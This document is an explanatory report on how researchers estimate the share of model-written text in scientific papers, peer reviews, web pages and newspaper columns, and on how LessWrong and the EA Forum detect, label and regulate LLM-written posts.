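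In Geng and Trotta's test, revision by GPT-3.5 doubled the frequency of "significant" in computer science abstracts, from 0.09 to 0.18 per abstract. Suppose its frequency in real abstracts had risen from 0.09 to 0.12. If models double the word's frequency, they must have edited a third of the abstracts. If they triple it, a sixth is enough. Nobody knows which instructions authors gave the models, so neither 18% nor 35% can be taken as the true share. Geng and Trotta call their figure a relative value and point out that it could exceed 100% if authors used more precise instructions. The marker-word method has the advantage of needing no sample of model text.

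### Why estimates for the same year differ so much

Gray estimates that models had a part in about 12% of all papers published in 2024. He took the fastest yearly growth in the use of a group of words before 2023, assumed that their use would have kept growing at that rate, and counted the papers above that projection. The use of "additionally", for instance, had never grown by more than 9% in a year, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. To be cautious, Gray counted only papers with at least two of the eight strongest marker words, which gave a surplus of about 730,000 papers. There was almost no surplus of papers containing "red", "blue" or "yellow", which models would not be expected to overuse.

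| Source | Texts | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Full papers in all fields, 2024 | Papers, as a minimum | 12% |
| Kobak's 2025 study | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts, as a minimum | 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, 2024 | Papers | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, 2024 | Sentences | 17–19% |
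| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Sentences | 22.5% |
| Geng and Trotta | Computer science abstracts, up to January 2024 | Abstracts, relative to a light revision | 35% |

Most of these estimates are compatible. Gray and Kobak did not correct for model-edited papers that their excess measures miss, so their figures are minimums. The contrast between 52% and 17–19% is more informative because both figures describe biomedical papers in the same archive. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the mixture method to more than two million of these papers and estimated that by 2024 models had generated 17% of the sentences in papers from English-speaking countries and 19% in papers from elsewhere. A model may therefore have been used on half of the papers but have written less than a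 fifth of the sentences. Some of the gap will come from the difference in methods, but a large gap would also be expected if many authors use a model for only a few paragraphs.

The 89% is therefore closer to the share of biomedical papers that are at least model-assisted, and quoting it as the model-written share is a misreading. LessWrong's rules would exempt many of these papers as lightly edited. Like any count based on wording, the figure cannot show where a paper's ideas came from.

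### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys give a rough check on these numbers. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing, such as copyediting or translation. Holzwarth and colleagues think this agrees well with their estimates, particularly since people may under-report their use. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Wiley counted people who use models at all, and someone who uses them occasionally may write most of their papers without one. Biomedical papers also tend to have several authors, and only one of them needs to use a model for it to affect the paper.

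Word counts can't distinguish between kinds of use, so surveys are more useful for that. Holzwarth and colleagues list a spring 2024 survey in which 28% of 5,229 researchers had used a model to edit a paper, but only 8% had used one to write a first draft. In another, from late 2023 to spring 2024, 50% of 816 researchers had used models to fix grammar or rephrase, and 21% to draft paragraphs from their ideas. Editing was the more common use in both, and it leaves most of an author's epistemic agency intact. But these answers are more than two years old, and models have since become much better at writing complete drafts. The surveys also depend on what people are willing to admit.

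### When people change their words

All these methods assume that researchers know how people would write without models, which gets harder to know each year. People may pick up marker words from reading model text and even use them in conversation. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found such words becoming more common in unscripted academic talk on podcasts after ChatGPT's release. If someone picks up "delve" this way and uses it in a paper written without a model, these methods wrongly count the word as a sign of model use.

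People also avoid marker words once those words become notorious. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts soon after researchers publicly linked such words to ChatGPT in March and April 2024. "Significant", which had attracted less attention, kept rising. Other researchers attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the drop came too early for that, and the timing favours their explanation. They recommend tracking common words, including "is" and "are", which models use less than people do. Few authors would think to correct the frequency of such words.

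The words and phrases typical of model-written text also change with new models. Kosch and colleagues examined 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and found that the published marker words peaked around 2024 and then faded. Someone relying only on those words would conclude that CHI authors were giving up models. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found a change that a list of marker words from 2024 would miss. They counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology, a field that overlaps with AI safety research. It appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026, and it was even more frequent in papers that they had GPT models write.

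People's own adoption of marker words distorts the estimate less when the excess is large. Suppose a set of these words appears in 98% of papers and the fitted line predicts 82%. The formula then gives 89%. If people had picked up the words by themselves, so that the right prediction was 90%, the formula would still give 80%. Only an implausibly large change in human vocabulary would bring the biomedical figure for late 2025 below half. For the UK, where the excess was only a few percentage points, a small change could remove most of the estimate.

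### Why the method does not suit a small forum

Holzwarth and colleagues had about 11,000 papers a month. If a forum published 100 long posts a month, and "these" appeared in them at the same rates as in the biomedical abstracts, with 33% predicted and 50% observed, the bound would again be 25%. But with so few posts, chance would affect both the observed fraction and the fitted line, and the 95% range would run from roughly 6% to 44%. Pooling a year of posts would narrow the range but hide any change within the year.

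Word frequencies are also harder to interpret on a safety forum because posts often quote model output to discuss it, which would add marker words to posts that a person wrote. There is also little reason to trust a word list from biomedicine there, since Kosch and colleagues note that nobody has shown any published list to work outside the literature it came from. Researchers could build a list from the forum's older posts, but if its membership or topics had changed since 2022, the fitted line would mix those changes with the effect of models. Detectors that score each post separately can work with far fewer texts, though they also make errors.

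## Estimates from detectors run on single documents

A detector scores a text by how closely it resembles a model's writing. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. The fraction of texts flagged is a first estimate of the model-written share. But detectors sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss model writing, and the rates of both errors depend on the kind of text.

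### How a detector scores a text

Most of the accurate detectors are language models retrained to classify text. Researchers who measure model writing often use a commercial one called Pangram. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company that sells it, train it by a method they call "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". A synthetic mirror is a text that a model writes to match a human document in topic and length. Because the two texts share a topic, the detector has to learn to tell them apart by style. Hard negatives are human documents that an early version of the detector wrongly flags as model-written. The company searches large collections of human text for them, then retrains the detector on them and their mirrors.

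Another detector, *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), gives each token in a text a score based on whether the token, read in context, looks more like human writing or more like the writing of some family of models, such as GPT or Llama. The score for the whole text is the average of its highest-scoring quarter of tokens. This makes a few pasted model-written paragraphs easier to detect in a long human text, but it also means that MELD can flag a text that a person mostly wrote.

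Li and colleagues need only human text to set the threshold. If 1% of human texts score above some value, a threshold at that value gives a false positive rate of 1%, at least for similar texts. Raising the threshold lowers both this rate and the detection rate, the fraction of model-written texts that the detector catches.

### How often detectors are wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and product reviews. They had each of four models write a matching version of every passage. At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1–3% of the model passages. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of them but missed 37% of the passages by Claude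 Opus 4. The free detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

Pangram's vendor claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 100,000 for arXiv papers (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). This test was too small to confirm rates that low, because finding no errors in 1,992 passages shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate for such passages is below about 15 in 10,000.

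Other tests of Pangram have found differing false positive rates. The research organisation Epoch AI found no false positives among 495 passages of fiction, blogs and scientific writing, using the version available in June 2026. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust...* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found three among 150 magazine and newspaper articles, using a much earlier version. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), an open version of Pangram flagged about 1% of .com pages in samples from before ChatGPT's release, which is 100 times the vendor's overall figure.

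An error rate measured on one kind of text, or with one version of a detector, may not hold for another. LessWrong has posts going back to 2009, and running a detector on the older ones would show how often it wrongly flags that kind of writing. The check is imperfect if the detector's developers trained it on some of the same posts. For instance, Emi reports no false positives on ICLR and NeurIPS papers from before 2022, but says some of those papers were in Pangram's training data.

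Some people can do about as well as the software. Russell and colleagues showed 300 articles, half of them written by models, to five people who often use models for writing. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one article. Four people who rarely or never used models for writing did little better than chance on the first 60 articles, but were confident in their answers. The five frequent users looked for words typical of models, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, o1-pro, so a forum that relies on one moderator's judgment could do much worse than the group did.

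The detection rate varies more than the false positive rate. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram detected every passage that a model wrote from a plain request, but missed some in which models imitated a human author's style, most often in scientific writing. People can also alter a finished text to make it harder to detect. Text from new models can go undetected for a while. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), the biologist Richard She had several models rewrite sections of ten old papers. Pangram detected every section by three of the models, but only seven of the ten abstracts by a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had just released.

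Model-written mathematics is even harder to detect. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from old arXiv papers and had models write replacements after reading the rest of the paper. Pangram 4, using text extracted from the PDF, caught 69% of the prose by leading models but only 32% of the proofs. Adjusting its threshold to allow a false positive rate of 0.1% raised these figures to 87% and 66%. The researchers' own detector, SnapJudge, uses an image of the page and caught about 92% of both, but it had the advantage of being trained on passages that the same models wrote in the same way. When the researchers left one model at a time out of the training data for a smaller version, its detection rate for proofs fell from 88% to 81%.

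### From flagged posts to a share

Suppose a model wrote 50 (10%) of the 500 posts on a forum, and a detector flags 45 (90%) of those 50. The number of human posts it wrongly flags among the other 450 depends on its false positive rate.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written posts flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Human posts flagged | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Flagged share of all posts | 9.9% | 9.0% |
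| Share after correction | 10% | 10% |

At the lower false-positive rate, the forum would expect one false flag in about 22 batches of this size. At the higher rate, about one flag in eleven would be false. This difference matters a great deal because each false flag casts suspicion on a person's own work. If models wrote only 1% of the posts, the detector at the higher rate would catch an average of 4.5 model-written posts and wrongly flag almost 5 human ones, so more than half of its flags would be false.

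For estimating the share, though, the worse detector gives a raw figure closer to the truth, because its false flags happen to replace most of the posts it missed. It is better to correct for both errors than to hope that they cancel. If *T* is the true share, *D* the detection rate and *E* the false positive rate, the flagged share *F* is

F = T·D + (1 − T)·E.

Solving for *T* gives

T = (F − E)/(D − E).

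With a 1% false positive rate, this is (0.099 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 10%. With a 0.01% rate, it is (0.09009 − 0.0001)/(0.90 − 0.0001) = 10%.

The correction works only if *D* and *E* are right for the texts in question. Suppose the forum's members alter their text enough that the detector catches only 60% of model-written posts. It then flags 34.5 posts, or 6.9%, and anyone who assumes a detection rate of 90% will calculate a share of 6.6% instead of 10%. The formula can't reveal this mistake, because a low detection rate and a low share both reduce the number of flagged posts.

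Detectors give more precise estimates than the word-frequency method for small collections. If a model had written a quarter of a forum's 100 monthly posts, and both of the detector's error rates were known, the 95% range for the corrected share would be about 16% to 34%. The word-frequency method gave a range of 6% to 44% for a similar case.

### Computer science papers and proofs on arXiv

Of the texts researchers have measured, computer science papers on arXiv are some of the closest to AI safety writing, and they include many safety papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran Pangram on the titles and abstracts of 100 of these papers for each month from 2023 to 2025. It flagged 20.0% of reviews and 11.4% of other papers. Their "reviews" include surveys of a field and position papers, which argue for a view.

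Elazar and Antoniak also used the older mixture method, which estimates the model-written fraction of a whole collection from word frequencies. For papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, this method gave 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers, while Pangram flagged none. They treated the 13.1% and 1.9% as false positive rates, assumed a detection rate of 100%, and applied the formula above. The corrected estimates for 2023–2025 were 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for other papers.

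The two methods use different evidence, so their rough agreement over the three years is reassuring. Their estimates of how fast the share grew differ more. Pangram's figure for reviews rose from 7.4% in 2023 to 43.3% in 2025, although the paper's counts of flagged reviews imply about 39% for 2025. The mixture method's estimate rose from 12.9% to 28.2%.

Abstracts also seem to overstate how much of each paper a model wrote. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them. They didn't run it on the full text of papers whose abstracts it hadn't flagged, and some of those probably have model-written sections. Li and colleagues found that since 2022, scores on arXiv have risen more for conclusions, discussions and accounts of related work than for abstracts or methods. The word counts from biomedical papers showed a similar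 difference between Discussion and Methods sections.

This pattern matters for AI safety because much safety writing surveys other work or argues for a position. Elazar and Antoniak's results suggest that such writing contains more model text than ordinary computer science, whereas the word-frequency studies left open the possibility that it contains less, as the humanities do. Across ten branches of computer science, those with more reviews also tended to have more flagged papers. Computers and Society, where about half the papers are reviews, had the highest flagged share at 20.2%, compared with 9.9% for machine learning.

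In the study, Pangram flagged 15.9% of papers that the online library OpenAlex labels "safety research", and about 60% were reviews. But the label isn't specific to AI. The sample also contains only papers that arXiv's moderators accepted, so the share among submissions may well be higher.

Huang and colleagues took one theorem proof and one passage of prose from each sampled arXiv paper and scored the source files with a detector whose threshold they had set for a false positive rate of 0.01%. Among mathematics papers, the flagged share rose from almost zero before 2023 to 17.6% of proofs and 23.1% of prose in August 2026. The detector flagged 0.008% of proofs from 2018, 2019 and 2021, which is below the 0.01% target.

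The detector responds mainly to style. It flagged correct proofs by models nearly as often as incorrect ones. Its results therefore can't show that models did the reasoning in 17.6% of cases, even though a proof is the reasoning of a mathematics paper.

### Peer reviews and the meaning of "fully AI-generated"

Reviews of ICLR papers are part of how machine-learning researchers check each other's work, including work on safety. Emi ran Pangram's software on all the reviews for the 2026 conference. It classed 15,899 as "fully AI-generated", or 21% of the 75,800 reviews reported in Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), and found some sign of AI in more than half. The software found less AI text in the submitted papers, 9% of which it classed as more than half AI.

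These are the vendor's own results, from a version called EditLens that estimates how heavily a model edited a text. It sorts reviews into five categories, from text that a person wrote alone, through light, medium and heavy help from AI, to "fully AI-generated".

As a check, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022. It put none of them in the top category and wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, so false positives are unlikely to explain much of the 21%.

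It is less clear how the 21% wrote their reviews. "Fully AI-generated" is the top band of EditLens's score, which is based only on the finished text. A review could fall in that band whether the reviewer read the paper closely and had a model turn their notes into paragraphs, or uploaded the PDF and pasted the reply. Emi argues that many reviewers also let the model judge the paper, because reviews with more AI text gave papers higher scores. However, Li and colleagues found almost no such difference in the reviews their detector flagged for ICLR 2025.

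Two of the newer detectors are designed to distinguish text that a model polished from text that a model drafted, but their results conflict. Li and colleagues report that most of the arXiv sections MELD flagged looked like human text that a model had polished or paraphrased. MELD classed fewer than 2% of them as written from scratch by a model. Huang and colleagues report that their detector classed up to 31.1% of arXiv passages in a month as AI-generated, but never more than 1.1% as polished.

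The difference probably comes from what each team trained its detector on. Most of Li and colleagues' scientific examples were rewrites of human passages, and few were new text. Huang and colleagues produced their "generated" passages by giving a model the rest of the paper, and their "polished" ones with a single request to improve fluency and clarity. An author who gives a model some results and rough notes and asks for a paragraph is doing something between generating and polishing. Each detector has to assign that paragraph to the nearest category in its training data. For judging epistemic agency, the distinction between polishing and drafting matters most, and detectors can't yet make it reliably.

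Detectors seem to pick up heavier model use than word counts do. Richard She found that Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025, while the word-frequency method found signs of models in 77%. Some of the gap comes from the choice of papers, since the detector study covered only 13 well-known journals. But a model that corrects a few sentences can add marker words without making any passage look model-written, so the detector's figure is closer to the share of papers with model-written passages. Still, even at a very strict threshold, Huang and colleagues' detectors flagged between 17% and 42% of reviews that people had written and a model had only polished.

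### Whether use fell or detection did

Li and colleagues report that the share of sections MELD flagged in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category, fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. If this happened because authors in the field were giving up writing with models, it would be important evidence about the people closest to the AI safety debate.

In Li and colleagues' own tests, MELD caught 97.5% of model text at a false positive rate of 1%. If both rates held all year, the formula implies that the true share fell from about 48% to 30%. If the share instead stayed at 48%, the detection rate must have dropped to about 62%.

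A drop in detection seems the more likely explanation. MELD stayed the same throughout, while authors could switch to newer models. A second score, which measures how familiar a text looks relative to the human and model writing in MELD's training data, changed over the same months. Li and colleagues suggest that the models' style had changed. AI researchers probably adopt new models sooner than most people, so a change in style would show up early in cs.AI. Meanwhile, the share that Huang and colleagues' detector flagged in mathematics papers was still rising in August.

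MELD caught 98% of text by DeepSeek models, although its training data included nothing from that family, so text from a new model doesn't automatically go undetected. But those models were rewriting old passages on the researchers' instructions, which may not resemble what authors did in June. Authors may also have begun to edit model text more heavily, or moderators may have rejected more of it. In either case the flagged share would fall even if just as many people were drafting with models.

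Researchers could settle much of this by having the newest models write cs.AI sections and measuring how many MELD catches. They could also retrain MELD on text from those models and score the January and June papers again. If the June figure rose to match the January one, the original difference arose because MELD was missing text from newer models.

Updating a detector partway through a series creates the opposite error. On the same model-written prose from Huang and colleagues' dataset, given as source files, Pangram 3.3.2 detected 58% and Pangram 4 detected 80%. If models wrote a steady 30% of such passages, upgrading would raise the flagged share from 17% to 24%. Anyone tracking a forum over several years would need to rescore all its posts with each new version and check each version on text from the models in use at the time.

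### Web pages and newspaper columns

The estimated share of AI-written pages on the web depends heavily on which pages are counted. Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language web pages in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Many of the sampled pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages published after its release, the share was over a third. The first figure describes what someone would find by opening pages at random, and the second is closer to how people now write for the web. A forum with a long archive would have the same kind of gap between all its posts and its new ones.

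False positives matter more where a smaller share of pages is flagged. In January 2026, Pew's detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, up from about 1% before ChatGPT, so nearly all of that share is new. It flagged 1.0% of .edu pages, up from about 0.5%, so up to half of the flagged .edu pages may be human text.

Newspaper opinion pages are a closer comparison for safety writing, because people there argue under their own names. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that the news site Semafor ran Pangram on 310 guest columns published over about a month in the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*. Pangram rated 10 of them as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI. Probably none of the 50 would be mistakes at the vendor's false positive rate, but about three would be at the rate Pew found for old .com pages.

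About 3% of the columns were mostly AI-written by this measure, far below the shares for recent computer science papers or new web pages. Editors choose and rework guest columns, and two of the three newspapers restrict the use of AI in them, so the figure describes only what was published after heavy selection. Because the shares differ so much between similar kinds of writing, nobody can infer a safety forum's share from figures for other places.

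Albergotti suggests that, if Pangram is accurate, the other 260 authors did their own thinking, or perhaps had a subordinate do it, but some could have reworded a model's argument. A high score also doesn't show that an author did no thinking. Pangram rated a column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, as 100% AI. Schnell told Semafor, "I wrote this essay based on my own thinking", and said that ChatGPT had then refined a few arguments and checked the grammar. Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language.

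## Records and rules of LessWrong and the EA Forum

New users sometimes tell LessWrong's moderators that they didn't use AI for a post that the AI detector Pangram has flagged. The site relies on Pangram to screen first submissions, so frequent false positives would shut out newcomers who wrote their own posts. In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby (2026), a member of the LessWrong team, tested Pangram on 1,226 passages from the site's archive that predate 2020 and seemed especially likely to trigger the detector. They came from 658 authors, and Pangram flagged none of them. It also flagged none of 631 passages from 2020 to 2022, all but 20 of which predate ChatGPT.

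With 95% confidence, the false positive rate for passages like the older ones is below about 24 in 10,000, and it is probably lower for ordinary posts. So false positives can't explain many of the flags on the site. The test is weaker evidence about individual newcomers, because people who wrote for LessWrong a decade ago may differ from those who join now, for instance in how many write in a second language, and Pangram's developers may have trained it on some of the old posts.

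### Flagged posts by new and established users

Ruby also ran Pangram on samples of 160 posts a year, half by new users and half by established ones. This seems to be the only direct measurement of model-written text on a safety forum.

| Posts that Pangram flagged | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 16% | 74% |
| Established users | 3% | 6% |

With 80 posts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure is about 63% to 82%, so the rise among new users is far too large to be due to chance. The rise among established users, from about two posts in 2024 to about five in 2026, could easily be due to chance.

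The figures in the top row could arise even if no newcomers gave up writing for themselves. Suppose new users submitted 100 posts in some month of 2024, of which Pangram would flag 16. If the other 84 authors were still writing in their own words in 2026, adding about 239 model-written posts to theirs would bring the flagged share to 74%. Those posts could come from people who would not have written one without a model, or from bots. One reader of the EA Forum suspected that bots were signing up and posting by themselves. Another user there passed on reports from LessWrong's moderators that chatbots often encourage delusional people to post their theories on LessWrong.

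The total number of submissions would help tell these cases apart. In the example it more than triples, but it would have stayed at 100 if the original authors had switched to models. The difference matters a lot for epistemic agency, because authors who switched would have stopped writing their own posts, whereas in the other case they still write them but are harder to find.

The figure for established users is low. It is closer to what people usually have in mind when they worry about the safety debate, and it is probably also the better guide to the Alignment Forum, where only members can post. But authors can use models and still score low. Neel Nanda had described dictating four posts and having Gemini rewrite them, and a moderator found that all four scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector.

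### Counts by moderators and readers

Other evidence on the two forums is much rougher. A LessWrong moderator wrote that the site received about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day, and linked to 12 from the previous 12 hours. A user who wanted looser rules counted about 12 manual rejections for model writing over six months on the site's public list of rejected posts. The user compared this with the 507 posts accepted in February 2026 alone, and estimated that such rejections made up under 1% of posts.

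These counts are compatible because the user left out automated rejections, which were the vast majority. If a dozen model-written posts a day had arrived throughout February and moderators had rejected them all, they would have made up 40% of submissions. At the rate in the moderator's 12-hour example, the share would have been 57%. Ruby's percentages would give the same results if new users submitted between half and three quarters of all posts. That is plausible, but it is weak support because the moderator was describing a different period and nobody has published what proportion of posts come from new users.

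Rejections are also an uncertain measure of model writing. In *A letter to the editor*, a new member of LessWrong described reading the rejected posts to learn what was unacceptable, and being surprised at how many carried a note about suspected AI text. Someone replied that in practice the rule was about quality, and that nobody minded if people used AI skilfully. If moderators did apply the rule that way, rejections counted only the bad posts among those that sounded like a model.

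A daily reader of the EA Forum complained that 15 to 20 new posts appeared each day, and that many were long posts by brand-new users that turned out to be fully AI-generated. To illustrate this, the reader sorted one day's 14 posts. Even if the reader judged every post correctly, 14 posts are too few for a precise estimate of the share that is model-written. If half of them were, the 95% range for the underlying share would run from 27% to 73%. Another user looked at the same feed and couldn't tell which posts the complaint was about.

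### LessWrong's rules

The writer Gwern, who had proposed a rule on LLM writing, dates LessWrong's first one to 24 March 2025 in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* allowed established users to draft with a model if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. They were also supposed to spend at least one minute per 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A note on the page bars first-time writers from submitting any AI text.

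Authors could put labelled model text of any quality into a collapsible section, as long as the post made sense without it. They could also quote a model to discuss its output. AI agents could post only with a human collaborator who put substantial thought into the text and vouched for it. The one exception, which still stands, is for an agent with information that is not widely known and a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

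The moderators' reasons were mostly practical. In the discussion of the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, one moderator explained that some of the model text people submitted was about as good as the worst quarter of what was already on the site, which was itself below the standard they wanted. Checking each submission for truth and relevance would have taken a lot of time every day, and nearly all of them would have failed.

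The style requirement mattered most. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, it amounted to a ban on model writing, which the staff enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones. In March 2026 they replaced the tests of time and style with the current test, which is based on where the wording came from. Authors must put anything a model wrote or substantially revised, even if a person edited it afterwards, in a block that names the model or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Light editing is exempt, and so are facts and arguments found with a model's help, provided the author doesn't use the model's wording.

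Users immediately asked what the rules allowed. The moderators answered that borrowing meant copying whole phrases, such as headings typical of chatbots, and that picking up a useful term was fine. An edit is light if the model suggests changes to a few scattered sentences, and heavy if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. For cases in between, a footnote in the rules defines "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." Transcribing dictated speech is allowed if the editing afterwards is light.

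Established users' posts still go live without review, but LessWrong now automatically rejects any that score above a threshold on its detector, as it already did with new users' posts. The staff also lowered the threshold. The written rule covers how an author produced the text, but the detector scores only the finished text, so it would miss a violation in which a model rewrote every paragraph in a convincing imitation of the author's own style.

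In 2025 a moderator expected methods for telling model text from human text to stop working within months. Ruby's figures suggest that Pangram was still detecting a lot of model text in November 2026, though they don't measure how much it missed.

### Disclosure and labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's moderators considered banning model text or leaving everything to readers' votes, but chose a policy between the two, which *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) calls "liberal". A ban would lose posts by people who find models very helpful for getting their ideas across. Relying on votes would waste readers' time, because some posts look well made but turn out on closer reading to contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

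From 7 May 2026, authors who had used a model to write had to say so at the top of the post. The writer Owen Cotton-Barratt thought this placement implied that readers needed a warning, and that some authors might choose a worse way of working to avoid the disclosure. Toby Tremlett agreed that the policy was partly meant to make using AI for final drafts slightly less attractive. Another user, Austin, complained that people were now opening their essays by saying they had used a model for feedback or copy-editing, which the policy didn't require.

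The disclosure requirement failed because some authors disclosed when they had no need to, while others posted low-effort model text and stated that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The moderators had been running Pangram privately to decide which posts needed disclosure, and found it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July they dropped the requirement and began to label posts automatically. A post gets either no label or one of "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the boundaries so that posts with a small amount of model text would often get no label, and authors can appeal a label they disagree with.

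The two forums now differ most in how they treat posts that Pangram flags. LessWrong rejects them, unless the model text is in a labelled block. The EA Forum publishes them with a label, and if moderators think a post is poor or off-topic, they move it from the front page to the author's personal blog.

### Author effort and reader effort

Gwern argues for strict rules by treating a comment as an exchange of gifts, in which the author gives readers something worth having and readers give their time because they trust that the author tried. In this view, a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read. Pasting a chatbot's reply without improving it breaks this rule and gives readers nothing they couldn't have got by asking the chatbot themselves. Gwern doesn't object to using a model if the person checks the references, fixes the mistakes and improves the prose, because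 readers are relying on that work.

LessWrong's first policy asked anyone posting 1,500 words to spend half an hour on them, five times the six minutes a reader needs at 250 words a minute.

Even readers who never finish a bad post can lose out when model-written posts are added to a forum. Suppose it takes six minutes to tell whether a newcomer's post is good, and a good one is worth 30 minutes of a reader's time. Opening these posts is worthwhile if more than one in five is good. If 30 out of 100 are good, readers will open them. If 100 model-written posts are then added that look just as careful but have no useful content, only 15% are good, and readers stop opening newcomers' posts, including the 30 good ones. The EA Forum reader who complained about AI posts said they wanted stricter rules because the posts were drowning out newcomers they wanted to find.

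In *midtermist12's quick takes* on the EA Forum, midtermist12 objected to judging text by how someone produced it. A commenter replied that a long, well-organised text used to assure readers that its author knew something about the topic and had put in some effort. The commenter added that such a text in a chatbot's style might now come from days of thought or from a ten-word prompt, so it makes sense to read it with more suspicion.

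Vasco Grilo, another EA Forum user, doubts that weak posts take up much of readers' time, because readers can skim them and move on, and posts with few votes get little attention. But votes only help later readers, since somebody has to read a post first, and on LessWrong this falls mostly to the moderators. Reading a dozen 1,500-word posts a day in full would take them 72 minutes. The moderator who gave the figure of a dozen said that skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes, and that working out which had merit would take hours.

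Someone in the same EA Forum discussion suggested having a model pick out the new posts worth reading. If it chose well, the six minutes would shrink to almost nothing, and much of the argument from effort would no longer apply. The forum would then depend on a model to decide which arguments its members see, which is arguably a larger transfer of epistemic agency than letting models draft some of the posts.

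### Where to draw the line

Brad West has a job that takes more than 60 hours a week, and often has to choose between developing an idea over several rounds with a chatbot and not posting it. West felt increasingly alienated from the community after six years in it, and thought that a rule about drafting labels the wrong people. Authors can copy a model's bad research into their own words without needing a label, while those who draft with a model need one even if they check every step and revise the wording many times.

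An actual case supports the first half of that complaint. LessWrong's moderators had curated, or picked out for special attention, a post on solar storms. Its author had used a model for research, so rules about wording would not have stopped the post. A commenter later reported showing it to an expert, who judged that "The plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong." After learning of this, a moderator who had defended the choice conceded that the post probably had more errors than they would have wanted, but still thought the main thesis was fine and the complaints about AI were misplaced.

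Nick Laing accepts that the rules don't deal with bad research, because he expects other users to vote it down. He wants to know whose words he is reading, because for him half the value of a forum is contact between people. In February 2026 he polled the EA Forum in *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (NickLaing, 2026), asking only who should write the final words, not where the ideas should come from. His own answer was around 30%, which is about where he thinks a person's distinctive voice begins to fade.

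Comments on the poll ranged from refusing to let AI write a single sentence to accepting an entirely AI-written post that a human had looked over. Jeff Kaufman described writing a careful reply to a post and then learning that the person hadn't meant what they posted. Tremlett was surprised by how many people were comfortable with AI writing, but the poll can't establish the number because respondents interpreted the question in different ways. Some were thinking of current models and others of future ones that write as well as people, and West pointed out that the question could be about one's own posts or about everybody's.

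In a comment under the poll that Claude had helped to draft, a user called Evander H. put the acceptable figure at about 80% and called AI "just an efficiency tool" and words "the delivery mechanism". Laing asked whether Evander really believed that. Evander replied without a model this time, agreed that there were trade-offs, lowered the figure to perhaps 70%, and wrote, "I was wrong and influenced by Claude!" A single case can't show how often this happens, and Laing's reply may partly have persuaded Evander. But Evander had disclosed the model's help and taken ownership of the text, and still turned out not to hold the view in it.

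Nanda objected that LessWrong's rules put every kind of model help under a label he expected readers to treat as a sign of poor work. He thought labelling his dictated posts would have been destructive, and in practice he would have ignored the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested a scale for authors to report how much a model contributed. A moderator replied that marking a post "50% AI written" wouldn't help preserve testimony, because readers who saw "I was surprised by X" still couldn't tell whether anybody had been surprised. Nanda then offered to state that he stood by the text as fully as if he had written it himself. The moderator accepted this as roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it, having seen many new users make that promise about poor posts and some highly rated users misjudge their own.

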